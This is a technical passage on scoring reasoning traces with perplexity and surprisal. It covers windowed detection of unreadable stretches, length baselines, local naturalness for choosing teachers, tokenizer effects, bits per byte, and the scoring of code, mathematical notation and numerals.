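An evaluator can instead keep every token's surprisal and summarize the values differently. The table applies several summaries to the 20,000-token example. The assumptions are that ordinary text averages 0.5 nats in every window, that a window lines up with the unreadable stretch, and that 0.5 percent of ordinary tokens and 70 percent of tokens in the stretch exceed 6 nats.

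| Summary | Without the stretch | With the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole trace | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| Highest perplexity in any 1,000-token window | 1.65 | 3.49 |
| Highest perplexity in any 200-token window | 1.65 | 70 |
| Highest perplexity in any 100-token window | 1.65 | 2,980 |
| Share of tokens above 6 nats | 0.5% | 0.85% |

Windowed scores work best here because unreadable text often comes in a continuous run. The windows only determine which tokens to average, so the reference model can still use the earlier trace as context. The windows should overlap, because the boundary between two separate 100-token windows can fall in the middle of the stretch. Each window then averages only 4.25 nats, for a perplexity of 70. Moving the window 50 tokens at a time guarantees that one window contains at least 75 tokens of the stretch, for a perplexity of at least about 460.

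The highest window score also depends on trace length, because a longer trace has more chances to contain an unusual window. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary windows exceeds a threshold by chance, and windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 2 percent for a trace with 20 windows and 18 percent for one with 200. The evaluator can raise the threshold for longer traces or report how many windows exceed it.

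A high percentile of token surprisal grows less with trace length than the maximum does, but it can miss an unreadable stretch. A stretch of 100 tokens makes up only 0.5 percent of a 20,000-token trace, so the 99th percentile can still fall among the ordinary tokens. The 99.9th percentile would probably fall inside the stretch, but ordinary prose also contains isolated surprises, such as a new name or an unexpected choice of method. Because a percentile ignores order, 100 surprising tokens scattered through the trace could give the same result as 100 in a row.

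The share of tokens above a threshold also ignores order, but a single bizarre symbol can't dominate it, because a token with a surprisal of 20 nats counts no more than one with 7. In the table, the share rises by 70 percent while the average surprisal rises by only 7.5 percent. The same 100 tokens would still count for less in a longer trace.

#### Comparing traces of different lengths

These summaries help locate bad passages, but they don't fully correct for later tokens being easier to predict. One remedy is to compare traces at equal positions, for example over tokens 1 to 1,000 and then 1,001 to 2,000. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares models this way. It cuts all documents to the same length, starts each with a fresh context, and groups the positions into ranges that double in size.

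Comparing traces at the same token positions gives the tokens a similar amount of context, but the traces may be at different stages. The 1,000th token of one trace may be part of its conclusion while another trace is still exploring the problem. Later positions also include only the traces long enough to reach them, which may come mostly from hard problems. Cutting every trace to the length of the shortest keeps the set of traces the same at every position, but discards later text that might contain an unreadable passage.

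With a length-matched baseline, the evaluator scores the whole trace and compares the result with the scores of readable traces of about the same length on similar problems. On the earlier curve, the expected perplexity is 1.98 at 1,000 tokens and 1.75 at 10,000. If a policy's traces grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens and their perplexity fell from 1.98 to 1.90, the raw score would improve, but the longer traces would be less predictable than expected for their length.

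Suitable baselines for 10,000-token traces are hard to find because people rarely write solutions that long. Traces from an earlier version of the policy are easier to obtain, but the few unusually long ones may come from the model getting stuck in a loop. Looping traces would set a misleadingly low baseline, so someone has to read the long ones before using them.

### Local naturalness

Just and colleagues also limit the context, but they do so to choose reasoning traces from several teacher models for training a smaller student. An earlier method, GRAPE, chooses the response with the highest average log-probability under the student, which is the one with the lowest perplexity. They found that GRAPE generally worked when all the responses came from one teacher and were fairly short, but failed when they compared long traces from different teachers.

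Their alternative, local naturalness, scores each step of a trace given the problem and only a few preceding steps. If the trace has steps $s_1,\dots,s_p$ and the student is $\pi_S$, the corresponding average surprisal is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\left[-\frac{1}{|s_i|}\log\pi_S(s_i\mid x,s_{i-k},\dots,s_{i-1})\right]$$

where $|s_i|$ is the number of tokens in step $i$. In the main experiments, each step was a sentence and $k$ was 4. Lower surprisal means greater local naturalness.

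Just and colleagues had three teachers write solutions to 817 mathematics problems until each reached the correct answer. They scored the traces with the student before training, then trained a separate copy of the student on each teacher's traces. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which averaged 44.5 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks before training.

| Teacher | Accuracy after training (%) | Surprisal with full context (nats) | Local surprisal (nats) |
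|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 63.7 | 0.800 | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9 | 0.895 | 0.241 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.9 | 0.888 | 0.218 |

Local surprisal ranked the teachers correctly, but the teacher with the lowest full-context surprisal produced the worst student. The ranking was the same with a 7-billion-parameter student. With three teachers, though, a random ordering would be correct one time in six.

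They also used the score to choose one trace per problem from the combined traces of all three teachers. The 32-billion-parameter student reached 72.6 percent with the most locally natural traces, 63.2 percent with those chosen by full-context probability, and 65.1 percent with a random choice. The smaller student reached 44.0, 41.2 and 40.7 percent, in the same order.

*The Signal is in the Steps* (ICML 2026), the revised paper by Just and colleagues, argues that students learn by recombining familiar steps rather than memorizing whole solutions. It also argues that averaging over steps reduces dilution because a trace has far fewer steps than tokens. But having fewer steps doesn't by itself reduce dilution, because if every step has the same number of tokens, averaging over steps gives exactly the same result as averaging over tokens. In the 20,000-token example, suppose ordinary steps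 have 25 tokens and the unreadable stretch is one 100-token sentence. The stretch then raises the step average to only 0.509 nats, compared with 0.5375 for the token average. Any benefit must come from the shorter context or from giving more weight to short steps.

#### An independent test

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested local surprisal with 11 teachers and five students. Each teacher wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. Local surprisal had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the students' performance after training, barely stronger than the 0.49 for ordinary average surprisal. Average trace length had a slightly stronger correlation than either, at 0.53.

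Their own measure divides the sum of the tokens' ranks in the student's predictions, with each rank capped at 100, by the sum of their surprisals. A low value means the tokens are improbable but still rank high among the student's predictions. The measure had a correlation of 0.86, which suggests that the best training traces are somewhat unfamiliar to the student, rather than as natural as possible.

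The two groups also report opposite effects from shortening the context. For DeepSeek-R1's traces, Yang and colleagues report that removing distant context raised the average surprisal under Qwen2.5-7B from 0.83 to 1.35 nats. Just and colleagues report that a shorter context lowered it from 0.80 to 0.26 nats under the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They suggest that students lose track of information in very long inputs, but in the example of 1228, distant context makes tokens easier to predict. Differences in the problems, or in how the groups divided and averaged the steps, may explain part of the discrepancy.

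#### What this means for human readers

Both studies judged a trace by how much it helped a student model. They didn't ask people to read the traces, so their results provide little evidence about whether a person could follow them.

The shorter context could still make the score more useful for judging readability. Like scoring a trace in separate segments, it would make undefined terms surprising again, but it would also penalize the correct use of earlier definitions. It would also miss a change in the meaning of $n$ halfway through a trace if each sentence followed smoothly from the previous four.

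## How tokenization changes the score

Perplexity averages surprisal over tokens. Each reference model divides text into tokens with its own tokenizer, a program that uses a fixed vocabulary of text pieces. Two tokenizers can divide the same trace into different numbers of tokens, which changes the average even when both models give the trace the same probability.

### How a tokenizer splits text

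*Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains byte-pair encoding, which most current models use. Developers start with a vocabulary of single bytes, then repeatedly find the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a body of text and add the merged pair to the vocabulary. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always produces the same tokens. Common words usually become one token, while rare words stay in several pieces. Tokens don't run across the spaces between words, and in most vocabularies the space before a word belongs to the word's first token.

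Vocabularies differ because developers build them from different text and stop merging tokens at different sizes. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens and Llama 3.1's has 128,000, as Dong and Qin report in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026). A technical term may be one token in one vocabulary and three in another, and tokenizers also group digits differently.

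### From tokens to bytes

Suppose two models each give a 50-byte string a total surprisal of 20 nats, or a probability of about two in a billion. The first model's tokenizer splits the string into 10 tokens and the second's into 16. Their perplexities are

$$\exp\left(\frac{20}{10}\right)=7.39\qquad\text{and}\qquad\exp\left(\frac{20}{16}\right)=3.49$$

The second score is less than half the first, although the models predicted the string equally well. A byte-level model that gave the string the same probability would have a perplexity of 1.49.

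To remove this effect, an evaluator can divide the total surprisal by a length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. With $s_t$ in nats, $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes, the number of bits per byte is

$$\mathrm{BPB}_q(z)=\frac{1}{B\ln 2}\sum_{t=1}^{N}s_t=\frac{N}{B}\log_2\mathrm{PPL}_q(z)$$

In the example, 20 nats is 28.85 bits, so both models score 0.577 bits per byte. The second form of the equation uses the perplexities and gives the same score, with 0.2 × 2.885 for the first model and 0.32 × 1.803 for the second. Bits per character divides by the number of characters instead. In plain English text almost every character takes one byte, so the two measures are nearly identical.

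Using bits per byte instead of per-token perplexity can also change which of two texts looks more predictable under the same reference model. Suppose a rare 15-byte term takes five tokens. The first has a surprisal of 8 nats and the others have 0.1 nats each, because the beginning of the term makes the rest easy to predict. The term averages 1.68 nats per token, so it looks much more predictable than a common 6-byte word that is a single token with a surprisal of 3 nats. Per byte, the rare term is slightly less predictable, at 0.56 nats compared with 0.5. A policy could therefore lower its per-token perplexity by using more words that the tokenizer splits into many tokens.

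Neither bytes nor characters give a fair comparison between scripts. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Greek letter two and a Chinese character three. The table compares a sentence with its two translations, each with an assumed total surprisal of 45 bits.

| Language | Characters | Bytes | Bits per character | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
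| Greek | 60 | 110 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Chinese | 20 | 60 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

All three sentences have the same total surprisal, but Greek looks easier to predict than English when scored per byte, and Chinese looks harder than English when scored per character. An evaluator who has translations of the same text can compare the totals. Without translations, the evaluator needs a separate baseline for each language.

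Dividing by bytes also doesn't correct for the tokenizer's effect on how much text fits in the context window. At the rates in the example, a 1,024-token window would hold 5,120 bytes for the first model but only 3,200 for the second, so the second model would have less earlier text to work from on a long trace. The evaluator can reduce this difference by giving both models windows of the same size in bytes, within each model's limit.

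### One text, many token sequences

The pieces that merge into a long token usually stay in the vocabulary, so many token sequences can spell the same text. The tokenizer outputs only one of them, called the canonical sequence. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) counts 78 sequences for "Hello, world" with GPT-2's vocabulary. The number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

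A language model gives each sequence its own probability, and the probability of the text $x$ is the sum over all of them:

$$q(x)=\sum_{z:\,\mathrm{dec}(z)=x}q(z)$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ turns tokens back into text. The usual score counts only the canonical sequence, so it can overstate the text's surprisal but never understate it.

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, estimated how much a text's other possible token sequences add to its probability. They trained English and German models on news, using a tokenizer that assigns probabilities to alternative splits. For each test document, they scored up to 128 splits with the language model and combined the results. They calculated perplexity per word rather than per token because the splits had different numbers of tokens. On held-out English news, perplexity fell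 from 22.62 to 22.56. On scientific abstracts, which were less like the training text, it fell by up to 1.9 percent, from 179.20 to 175.87. Only about five splits contributed much to the total for the abstracts.

Later estimates disagree. Dong and Qin cite a 2023 study by Chirkova and colleagues in which the sum improved log-likelihood by less than half a percent in most cases. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) likewise reports that the canonical sequence is in practice the most likely one and that its probability is very close to the text's. Vieira and colleagues found a much larger difference on the first 4,000 bytes of a standard Wikipedia test set:

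| Model | Canonical sequence (bits per byte) | Estimated sum (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.56 |

At four bytes per token, the change for the larger Llama model would lower its perplexity from 6.2 to about 4.4. Their algorithm reads the text one byte at a time and keeps a small set of token sequences that agree with the text so far. It drops any sequence that the next byte contradicts, extends the others, keeps the most probable few and adds up their probabilities. Keeping two groups of sequences worked almost as well as keeping 128. Vieira and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the canonical sequence often not being the most likely one, which directly contradicts *Where is the signal in tokenization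 space?*

The test text was very short. This version of the dataset also puts spaces around punctuation marks, which might make the canonical split unusual for models trained on ordinary text. The larger figure needs testing on more text, including reasoning traces, before evaluators rely on it.

If the sum lowered every trace's score by the same proportion, ignoring it wouldn't affect their ranking, but Cao and Rimell's results suggest that it matters more for unfamiliar text. The usual score may therefore slightly exaggerate how unnatural technical traces are. Correcting this for every trace would be slow. At the fastest setting, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model processed about 36 bytes per second, so an 80,000-byte trace would take about 37 minutes.

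### Original tokens and decoded text

The reference model's tokenizer always encodes human text as the canonical token sequence. A policy samples its tokens one at a time, so it can write "The" as the single token "The" or as "T" followed by "he". Both decode to the same text, so if an evaluator saves the text and encodes it again, the tokenizer replaces the two pieces with one token. *T1* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, calls this token drift. It occurs whenever $\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(z))\ne z$, where $z$ is the sampled token sequence and $\mathrm{enc}$ and $\mathrm{dec}$ are the tokenizer's encoding and decoding functions.

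Token drift is a known problem in reinforcement learning because the trainer may update the policy on tokens the policy did not generate. *Polar* (2026) notes that a provider's interface may return text without the exact tokens. *ProRL Agent* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the sampled tokens and their log-probabilities together throughout training.

To find out how often re-encoding changes the tokens, Dong and Qin took four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and sampled eight responses to each of 256 problems. They tested three-digit addition, and GSM8K with and without chat formatting. Re-encoding changed 4.1 to 5.2 percent of Qwen2.5-0.5B's GSM8K responses, but no more than 0.4 percent of responses in any other setting. At most 0.08 percent of the tokens differed. Of the 274 stretches that changed, 201 ended up with fewer tokens, as when "T" and "he" merged into "The". Another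 65 kept the same number of tokens but were split in a different place, and only 8 ended up with more.

A word with a non-canonical tokenization can still have very high surprisal. Cao and Rimell measured the average surprisal of words in held-out news. It was 4.19 nats at a word's first appearance, 2.59 when the word returned with the same tokens and 16.69 when it returned with different tokens. The low surprisal of copied text therefore depends on the tokens matching, even though a reader would see the same text either way.

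These figures give a rough upper estimate of the effect on a trace's score. If 0.08 percent of the original tokens each had 14 nats of extra surprisal, the average would rise by 0.011 nats and perplexity by 1.1 percent. A single word with that much extra surprisal would raise the perplexity of a 100-token window by 15 percent, so the effect matters more when an evaluator is looking for unreadable passages. The true effect is probably smaller, because Cao and Rimell's splits came from a tokenizer rather than from a policy that assigned them high probability.

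The responses in the audit had at most 200 tokens, and Dong and Qin sampled them before doing any training of their own. Long traces from a heavily trained policy could contain more non-canonical sequences.

Decoded text is better for judging naturalness because it is what a person reads, and any reference model can score it. Scoring the original tokens requires a reference model with the same vocabulary, such as the policy's own base model, and also penalizes unusual token splits that readers can't see.

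Some other measurements require the original tokens. To estimate the divergence between the policy and the reference model, a developer must score the same token sequence with both. Comparing the original and re-encoded tokens would also show whether non-canonical sequences become more common during training, which nobody could detect from the text alone.

### Assigning surprisal to words

Evaluators often want a list of the most surprising words in a trace. Ranking words by the sum of their tokens' surprisals gives wrong results when the vocabulary marks only the beginnings of words. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) illustrates the error with "I was a mat in France" and "I was a matron in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron". The probability of the token " mat" therefore covers both words, so "mat" can never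 appear less probable than "matron".

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive essentially the same correction as Oh and Schuler. Let $c$ be the preceding text and $b(c)$ the total probability that the next token begins a new word or ends the text. Then the probability of word $w$ is

$$P(w\mid c)=q(\text{tokens of }w\mid c)\,\frac{b(c,w)}{b(c)}$$

Suppose the model assigns " mat" a probability of 0.01 after "I was a", and then assigns 0.9 to "ron" and 0.1 to the start of a new word. The uncorrected probabilities are 0.01 for "mat" and 0.009 for "matron". The correction multiplies the probability of "mat" by the 0.1 chance that the word ends there, which gives 0.001. If every other word boundary is certain, "matron" stays at 0.009 and is nine times as likely as "mat".

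The correction mostly moves surprisal between neighboring words. If " in" has a probability of 0.05 after " mat", its uncorrected surprisal is 3.0 nats, partly because the model gave "ron" a high probability. The correction raises the surprisal of "mat" from 4.6 to 6.9 nats and lowers that of "in" to 0.7, leaving their total at 7.6. Over a whole text, every $b$ cancels except the first and the last. The correction therefore barely changes a trace's perplexity, but without it, a list of the trace's most surprising words could include the wrong ones.

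Many of the reading-time studies used uncorrected probabilities. Pimentel and Meister found that the correction slightly but consistently improved how well surprisal predicted reading times on four English datasets. Oh and Schuler found that it worsened predictions on two datasets, and they suspect that the difference comes from the regressions. They also found that the correction reduced the predicted delay in one type of garden-path sentence, on the words after the misreading becomes apparent. Language models may therefore underestimate this delay even more than earlier studies suggested.

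### Where the trace begins and ends

The boundary between the problem and the trace can create surprisal unrelated to the writing. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the words "In the kingdom of the blind, the" and found that " one" had a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" without its leading space fell to 0.0000005, a surprisal of about 14.5 nats. A separate space token rarely comes before a word in GPT-2's training text, because the tokenizer normally includes the space in the word's token.

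This would hardly affect the average over a long trace. But if an evaluator tokenizes each step separately and leaves a space at the end of the context, the same error would multiply the perplexity of a 25-token step by about 1.8. Tokenizing the whole text once and then selecting the tokens to average avoids this error within the trace. The evaluator should also move any space at the end of the problem statement to the start of the trace. If a token spans the boundary, the evaluator should report whether the average includes it.

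A policy's tokenizer usually has single tokens for the chat markers that separate the problem, the trace and the answer. A different reference model's tokenizer may split these markers into many unfamiliar pieces, adding surprisal unrelated to the prose. The evaluator should remove the markers, or keep them as context but exclude them from the average. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) takes a related approach in its experiments, retokenizing the task text but not the markers.

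The reverse error occurs when a policy spells out a marker in ordinary tokens and re-encoding turns that text into the marker itself. Dong and Qin found three Llama responses where this happened, which could make the reference model treat the rest as a new message. Tokenizers often have a setting that prevents this. Reformatting a saved conversation can also change its text. Reapplying a chat template preserved the text in only two of the six cases Dong and Qin constructed, so evaluators should save the trace exactly as the policy wrote it.

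Rare Unicode characters may have no token of their own, so the tokenizer splits them into several byte tokens. If a length limit cuts the trace between those tokens, decoding produces a replacement symbol. In three responses from the audit, both the original and re-encoded tokens decoded to that symbol, so comparing the text would have missed that the tokens differed. An evaluator should drop the incomplete character before scoring. Some characters also have two encodings that look identical. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Converting every text to the same standard form prevents this difference from changing the score.

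### Settings to publish with a score

A published score should state:

- the exact versions of the reference model and its tokenizer;
- whether the evaluator scored the original tokens or decoded text, and how many tokens changed if both were available;
- whether the score covers only the canonical sequence or sums over others;
- how the evaluator joined the problem to the trace, including spaces and any token across the boundary;
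- the treatment of chat markers, incomplete characters and alternative Unicode forms;
- the context window and stride;
- whether word-level results include the boundary correction;
- the total surprisal and its unit, with the number of tokens, bytes and characters in the text that the average covers.

With the last item, anyone can convert the score from perplexity to bits per byte or bits per character without running the model again.

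## How notation, code and numerals are scored

Reasoning traces in mathematics and programming are full of formulas, variable names and numbers. With most current reference models, this notation lowers a trace's average surprisal, although people often assume that it gives good technical writing a bad score because it looks so unlike ordinary prose. The remaining surprisal comes mostly from a few kinds of token, some of which have nothing to do with how well the trace reads.

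### Code and mathematics are usually easy to predict

In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Hindle, Barr and colleagues compared English with ten Java projects. They removed comments from the code, split it into names, keywords and punctuation, and trained n-gram models on 90 percent of each body of text to predict the rest. The cross-entropy of English fell from about 10 bits per token without context to just under 8 bits with it. For code, it fell below 2 bits in some cases. Cross-entropies of 8 and 2 bits correspond to perplexities of 256 and 4.

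Java's strict grammar explains part of the difference, because a closing bracket or semicolon is often the only token that fits. To test whether grammar explained all of it, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine. The cross-entropy was always higher than on unseen code from the same project, so the models had also learned each project's own names and habits. *Bringing Structure to Naturalness* (2025) summarizes earlier results as showing that code is about as predictable as English, or more so when small graphs represent the code. But in its own tests on syntax trees, some programming languages were less predictable.

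Current language models give a clearer answer. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, scored 80 base models on text published in July 2026, with 500 samples in each of 14 categories. They report how far each model could compress the text, which converts directly to bits per byte (total surprisal divided by length in bytes):

| Type of text | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
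|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| News | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| English encyclopedia | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Markdown documents | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Computer science papers | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Python code | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| C++ code | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

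All four models predicted mathematics papers better than news, and code much better than either. The four include Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and a model with under a billion parameters. Among the files from code repositories, only Markdown was about as hard to predict as ordinary prose. Markdown files mix explanation with commands and bits of code, as many reasoning traces do.

Papers and published code are more polished than a trace, which limits the comparison. Some of the July 2026 code may also be machine-written, which could make it more predictable than code that people write.

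Per-token perplexity widens the gap because notation breaks into short tokens. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen* (2026) reports that, with the Qwen3.8 tokenizer, single-byte tokens make up 36 percent of mathematical text and 31 percent of code, against 18 percent of English web text. Code averages 3.47 bytes per token, so 0.27 bits per byte is a perplexity of about 1.9. News at 0.66 bits per byte would have a perplexity of 7.8 if it averaged 4.5 bytes per token.

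If the reference model predicts notation more easily than prose, a policy could improve its score just by writing more formulas. For example, if notation averages 0.3 nats per token and prose 1.2, increasing notation from 40 to 80 percent of the tokens lowers the average from 0.84 to 0.48 nats and perplexity from 2.32 to 1.62. The score improves by 30 percent, although the prose is no clearer and there is less of it to explain the formulas.

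### One derivation, token by token

A short example shows where the surprisal in technical text comes from. The problem is "Two numbers have a sum of 47 and a product of 312. What is the sum of their squares?" The trace is "Square the sum: (p+q)^2=p^2+2pq+q^2, so p^2+q^2=2209-624=1585."

The surprisals below are invented for illustration. They are for a hypothetical reference model that has the problem as context and is good at algebra but unreliable at arithmetic. Its tokenizer gives every symbol and digit its own token.

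| Text | Tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Square` | 1 | 3.0 | The solution could begin in many ways |
| `the sum:` | 3 | 1.0 | The phrase is partly fixed once it has begun |
| `(` | 1 | 0.5 | A formula is likely after the colon |
| `p` | 1 | 3.0 | The letter is arbitrary, and `x` is more common |
| `+q)^2` | 5 | 0.5 | `q` usually goes with `p`, and the words describe the rest |
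| `=p^2+2pq+q^2` | 12 | 0.3 | Algebra leaves almost no choice |
| `, so` | 2 | 1.2 | The argument could turn elsewhere |
| `p^2+q^2=` | 8 | 0.6 | The problem asks for this quantity |
| `2209` | 4 | 4.0 | The model would have to square 47 |
| `-624` | 4 | 1.5 | The model would have to double 312 |
| `=1585` | 5 | 5.0 | The model would have to subtract |
| `.` | 1 | 0.1 | The sentence is complete |

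The total surprisal is 20.7 nats over 47 tokens, for a perplexity of 1.55. The three stretches of routine algebra contain more than half the tokens but only 7 percent of the surprisal. The three numbers and the signs before them contribute 51 percent.

Suppose a better reference model can do the arithmetic, so the surprisal of those numbers falls from 10.5 nats to 0.7. The perplexity drops to 1.26 even though the trace is unchanged. The word "Square", which expresses the idea behind the solution, then accounts for 28 percent of the trace's total surprisal instead of 14 percent.

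If the trace had ended in 1595, the weaker model would have assigned the wrong answer about the same surprisal as the right one, while the better model would have assigned the wrong digit a high surprisal. A numeral's score therefore depends on how well both the policy and the reference model do arithmetic, which has little to do with naturalness.

### Reference models that have seen little notation

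As critics often complain, reference models trained mainly on prose can assign very high perplexity to notation and code. *Paloma* (2023) trained six models of the same size on different collections of text and tested them on hundreds of kinds of writing. The model trained on C4, a cleaned set of web pages, had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from arXiv. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of only 50,000, so the C4 model often gave high probability to the wrong tokens. Two other models trained only on web pages had perplexities of 21,652 and 1,409 on a programming language for music.

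The three models whose training text included curated sources did not have such spikes. *Paloma* suggests that a single set of cleaning rules may have removed some kinds of text from the web collections entirely. Mathematics can also be lost when text is extracted from web pages. *OpenWebMath* (Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2023) explains that pages store equations as images, inside scripts or between markers that vary from site to site, and that most extraction programs fail to recover them properly. A model trained on the extracted text may have seen many mathematical pages without their equations.

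Cleaning training data can improve a model's predictions of conventional prose while making its predictions of other text worse. *The Pile* (2021) compared models trained on equal amounts of text from different collections. On Wikipedia text, a model trained on the cleaned web collection CC-100 had a perplexity of 8.27, compared with 11.75 for one trained on raw web pages. On the Pile's own mixture, which includes papers and code, the CC-100 model did worse, at 1.33 bits per byte against 1.13 for the raw-page model. The model trained on the Pile scored 0.94.

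Current models still differ, though far less. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.47 bits per byte on mathematics papers and 0.78 on fiction, while marin-32b-base, a model of nearly the same size, averaged 0.51 and 0.76. Because Qwen2.5-32B is better at mathematics and marin-32b-base is better at fiction, switching between them would change how a trace full of formulas compares with one written mostly in words.

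### New symbols and arbitrary names

Even a reference model that knows mathematics can't predict an arbitrary choice of letter. The surprisal of a new symbol is usually harmless if the trace defines it, and later uses become easier to predict. This may be why a long context helps especially with mathematics. Tan and colleagues tested three models on four kinds of scientific paper, and the predictions of all three improved fastest on mathematics with more preceding text. For Qwen3-8B, surprisal in mathematics papers fell by about 0.04 bits per byte each time the position in the paper doubled.

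Names in code differ from single letters because they can help or mislead a reader. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, kept the preceding code fixed and changed only one variable's name. Names that suited the context needed the fewest bits, followed by vague, misleading and deliberately obscure ones. The penalty for a surprising name is useful here because it flags names that may confuse a reader.

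Some surprising code contains mistakes. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* examined about 7,139 bug fixes in ten Java projects and found that code with bugs tended to be less predictable than other code. A score that ignores all surprisal in notation would discard this evidence of bugs.

The names used in code can also distort comparisons between writers. *What is the Difference Between Me and You* (2026) trained n-gram models on code by people and by three language models, then measured how predictable each author's code was from the rest of that author's work. The ranking varied between programming languages until the study replaced the names with a standard form, which made human code the least predictable in every language. Varied names in an OpenAI model's Python and a Qwen model's C had hidden how regular the underlying code was.

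### Numerals

Some tokenizers give every digit its own token, while others group up to three digits. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability equally over the 9,000 four-digit numbers when predicting a result. The numeral then has a surprisal of about 9.1 nats however the tokenizer splits it, but its perplexity would be 9.7 with four tokens, 95 with two and 9,000 with one. Measuring bits per byte instead would remove this difference, but not the surprisal itself, which arises because the model can't calculate the result.

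A number's leading digit also affects its score. Many collections of real-world numbers follow Benford's law, under which about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. A model that has learned this pattern but can't calculate the answer assigns a leading 9 at least 1.8 nats more surprisal than a leading 1. Two equally clear traces could therefore score differently because one answer is 187 and the other is 987.

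Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, studied numerals separately from words. They used records from a London heart and lung hospital and paragraphs from scientific papers. In the hospital records, numerals made up 4.3 percent of all tokens but over 40 percent of distinct tokens.

Spithourakis and Riedel tested a language model that was standard at the time on numerals in hospital records. The model predicted tokens from a small fixed vocabulary and replaced any numeral outside it with the same "unknown numeral" symbol. Its perplexity on the numerals was only 12, because it often had to predict just that symbol. When Spithourakis and Riedel divided the symbol's probability equally among all the numerals it stood for, the perplexity rose to 58,444.

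Their alternative first predicts whether the next token is a word or a numeral, and then predicts which one:

$$p(s_t\mid h_t)=p(c_t\mid h_t)\,p(s_t\mid c_t,h_t)$$

Here, $s_t$ is the token, $c_t$ is its class and $h_t$ is the model's summary of the earlier text. They tried several ways of predicting the numeral, including one that treats it as a point on a number line. For "46.1", this method multiplies the probability of using one decimal place by the probability that the value lies between 46.05 and 46.15. The table shows perplexity on numerals after the adjustment for unknown ones:

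| How the model predicts numerals | Hospital records | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| In one vocabulary with words | 58,444 | 3,505,856 |
| In a separate vocabulary | 496 | 551 |
| Digit by digit | 263 | 520 |
| As points on a number line | 226 | 683 |
| Combination of the last three | 198 | 521 |

The number line worked well for measurements such as heart volumes, but less well in the papers, where many numerals are labels, such as years or star catalog numbers. A reasoning trace contains both quantities and labels. The "3" in "Case 3" is a label that should be easy to predict from "Case 2", while the digits of a product depend on a calculation.

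Most of this difficulty is hidden in an overall average. In the hospital records, the digit-by-digit model had a perplexity of 263 on numerals and 3.99 on words, but 4.79 overall. Numerals contributed about 15 percent of the total surprisal, and they could contribute much more in a trace with long calculations.

Current models can write any numeral from its digits, so the unknown symbol is no longer a problem. But they can still be better at predicting notation than results. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's Gopher made some of its largest gains over earlier models on code and scientific papers, but did relatively worse on a set of mathematical exercises. That comparison is old, and newer reference models should calculate much better. Any model will still have trouble predicting a result that follows from several steps the trace leaves out.

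### The words that steer a trace

In ordinary reasoning, the tokens a model is least certain about are often plain English words. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and measured its entropy before each of more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 nats for about half the tokens and above 0.672 nats for a fifth.

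Tokens with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because", "suppose" and "assume", which often change the direction of the argument or introduce an assumption. Tokens with low average entropy included word endings, code fragments and pieces of mathematical expressions. This agrees with the compression results, since notation mostly continues a step already begun.

Two experiments suggest that the uncertain positions matter for getting the answer right. In the first, Wang and colleagues found that lowering the sampling temperature at these positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. In the second, they trained models with RLVR but updated them only on the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on every token, this raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model by 7.71 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME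 2025. The gains were smaller at 14 billion parameters, and at 8 billion the two methods performed about equally well. Training only on the other 80 percent of tokens made performance much worse.

If the reference model's probabilities match the policy's, average surprisal equals entropy, so the tokens where the policy is most uncertain account for most of the score. Suppose the most uncertain fifth of the tokens averages 1.2 nats and the rest average 0.05. The overall average is then 0.28 nats, and the uncertain fifth contributes 86 percent of it.

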